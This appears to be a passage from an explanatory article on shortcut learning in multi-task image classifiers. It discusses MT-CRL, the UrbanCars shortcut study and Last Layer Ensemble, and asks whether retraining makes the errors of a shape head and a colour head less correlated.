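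They measured how strongly each answer responded to changes in the picture, and what share of that sensitivity came from the wrong digit. The share was 0.328 in the multi-task network and 0.261 in single-task networks. The multi-task network was also less accurate on the new pairs (84.6% versus 87.4%), although slightly more accurate on its training pictures. Sharing a backbone therefore seems to have increased a dependence that separate networks already had.

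### Penalising cues that don't stay useful

Hu and colleagues' remedy, MT-CRL, divides the backbone into several modules, eight in most of their experiments. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each combination of task and module. The head for task t receives

Σᵢ A_ti · Φᵢ(x)

where Φᵢ(x) is the output of module i and A_ti is the weight that task t gives it. One penalty reduces the correlation between different modules' outputs. Another pushes most weights towards zero, so that each task uses only a few modules.

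A third penalty compares sets of pictures in which the labels may be correlated differently. For each task it measures how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights varies between sets:

penalty = (1/E) · Σ_t Σ_e ‖g_te − ḡ_t‖²

Here g_te is the gradient for task t on set e, ḡ_t is its average over the sets, and E is the number of sets. Hu and colleagues used the training and validation sets.

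Suppose one module detects redness. Giving this module more weight helps the shape head in a set where every octagon is red, but helps less or does harm in a set with blue octagons. The two gradients differ, so the penalty discourages the shape head from using the module. If all octagons are red in both sets, the gradients match and the penalty has no effect. The method can't remove the link between octagons and red without some pictures in which one appears without the other.

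The penalty on correlated modules may even work against the intended separation. If octagons are nearly always red in training, a pure octagon detector and a pure redness detector will have nearly identical outputs, so the penalty discourages learning both.

MT-CRL improved task scores by an average of 5.5% relative to an ordinary multi-task network, across four image datasets and one dataset of film ratings. Without the gradient penalty, the gain was 3.0%. PCGrad and GradVac, two existing methods that only reduce conflicts between the tasks' gradients, each gained 3.5%.

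The two-digit pictures are the best evidence that the method reduces unintended dependence, because the links between their labels change by design. Accuracy rose from about 85% to 91–92%, and maps of the influential pixels showed that each answer relied mainly on its own digit. On Cityscapes, the segmentation score rose from 51.6 to 53.1, only slightly above PCGrad's 52.8. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that existing multi-task datasets don't record how the links between labels change. Some of the gains on street and indoor scenes may therefore have other causes.

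### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

A stop sign gives a shape classifier at least two unintended cues, the colour and the word. If engineers add blue octagons to the training set that all still say STOP, the classifier may rely more on the word. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many methods designed to remove shortcuts similarly made models rely less on one shortcut and more on another.

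The UrbanCars dataset contains pictures of cars pasted onto backgrounds, each with another object beside the car. The task is to classify the car as an urban type, such as a saloon, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background matches the car's type 95% of the time, and so does the object. For example, an urban car usually appears in a setting such as an alley, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a stop sign. The background and object vary independently within each type of car, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of training pictures.

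The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures with the same mix of cues as the training set, and the change in percentage points when one or both cues are misleading. "Balanced" means the researchers discarded training pictures until the cue no longer predicted the car's type.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
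| Background balanced | 92.6 | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object balanced | 93.1 | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both balanced | 71.1 | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Balancing the object cue removed the network's dependence on it but made the accuracy drop from a misleading background 3.9 times as large, because the background still matched the label 95% of the time. Balancing both cues avoids this but keeps only about 1% of the training pictures, compared with about 10% when balancing one. The smaller training set probably explains the fall in ordinary accuracy to 71.1%.

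Some methods try to infer the shortcut from a network's early mistakes, so that nobody has to label it. On UrbanCars, the result depended on how long that network had trained. After one pass through the data, its answers mostly followed the background. EIIL, one such method, used this network and reduced the background drop to 4.2 points but increased the object drop to 24.7. When EIIL used the network after two passes instead, the background drop was 21.5 points and the object drop was 6.8.

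Li, Evtimov and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on one backbone. Each final layer learns from pictures altered to break one kind of shortcut, for example by swapping backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new picture most resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The method nearly removed both dependences with little loss of ordinary accuracy. However, designers must already know which shortcuts exist and how to alter pictures to break them. For stop signs, they would need to vary both the colour and the word, as Dankworth and colleagues did in their synthetic images.

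### Whether the errors become less correlated

These three studies measured accuracy, compliance with rules and sensitivity to the wrong cue, but not how often two outputs fail on the same pictures before and after retraining.

Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that retraining has made a network's outputs less dependent on each other. Suppose a colour head and a shape head each err on 10% of pictures, with an error correlation of 0.5. If retraining halves both error rates but leaves the correlation unchanged, joint failures fall from 5.5% of pictures to 2.6%. But when the shape answer is wrong, the colour answer is still wrong about half the time, so it is hardly better as a check than before.

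Some newer methods come closer to what such a test would need. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) uses Clevr-4, a set of 100,000 synthetic images of objects that vary in shape, colour and texture. It trained a shape classifier while reducing the statistical dependence between features. Distance correlation, which is zero for independent quantities, fell to 0.038, and the features became significantly more useful for identifying colour and texture. Less dependent features might lead to less correlated errors, but these results cover only the features and the accuracy for each attribute, so they don't show whether errors became less correlated.

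*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) evaluates the outputs for individual attributes more directly, using a score called DCI. The score is 1 if each output carries information about only one true attribute and 0 if each output depends equally on all of them. DCI could reveal a shape output that depends on colour, but it isn't designed to detect two outputs that each depend on the right attribute and still fail on the same murky pictures.

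Researchers could test for joint failure by showing Dankworth and colleagues' impossible signs to a network with separate colour and shape heads. They would record both heads' errors before and after retraining, separately for sharp and blurred pictures. If retraining removed only the link between red and octagons, the shape head should make fewer errors on sharp blue octagons, but the two heads could still fail together on blurred ones.
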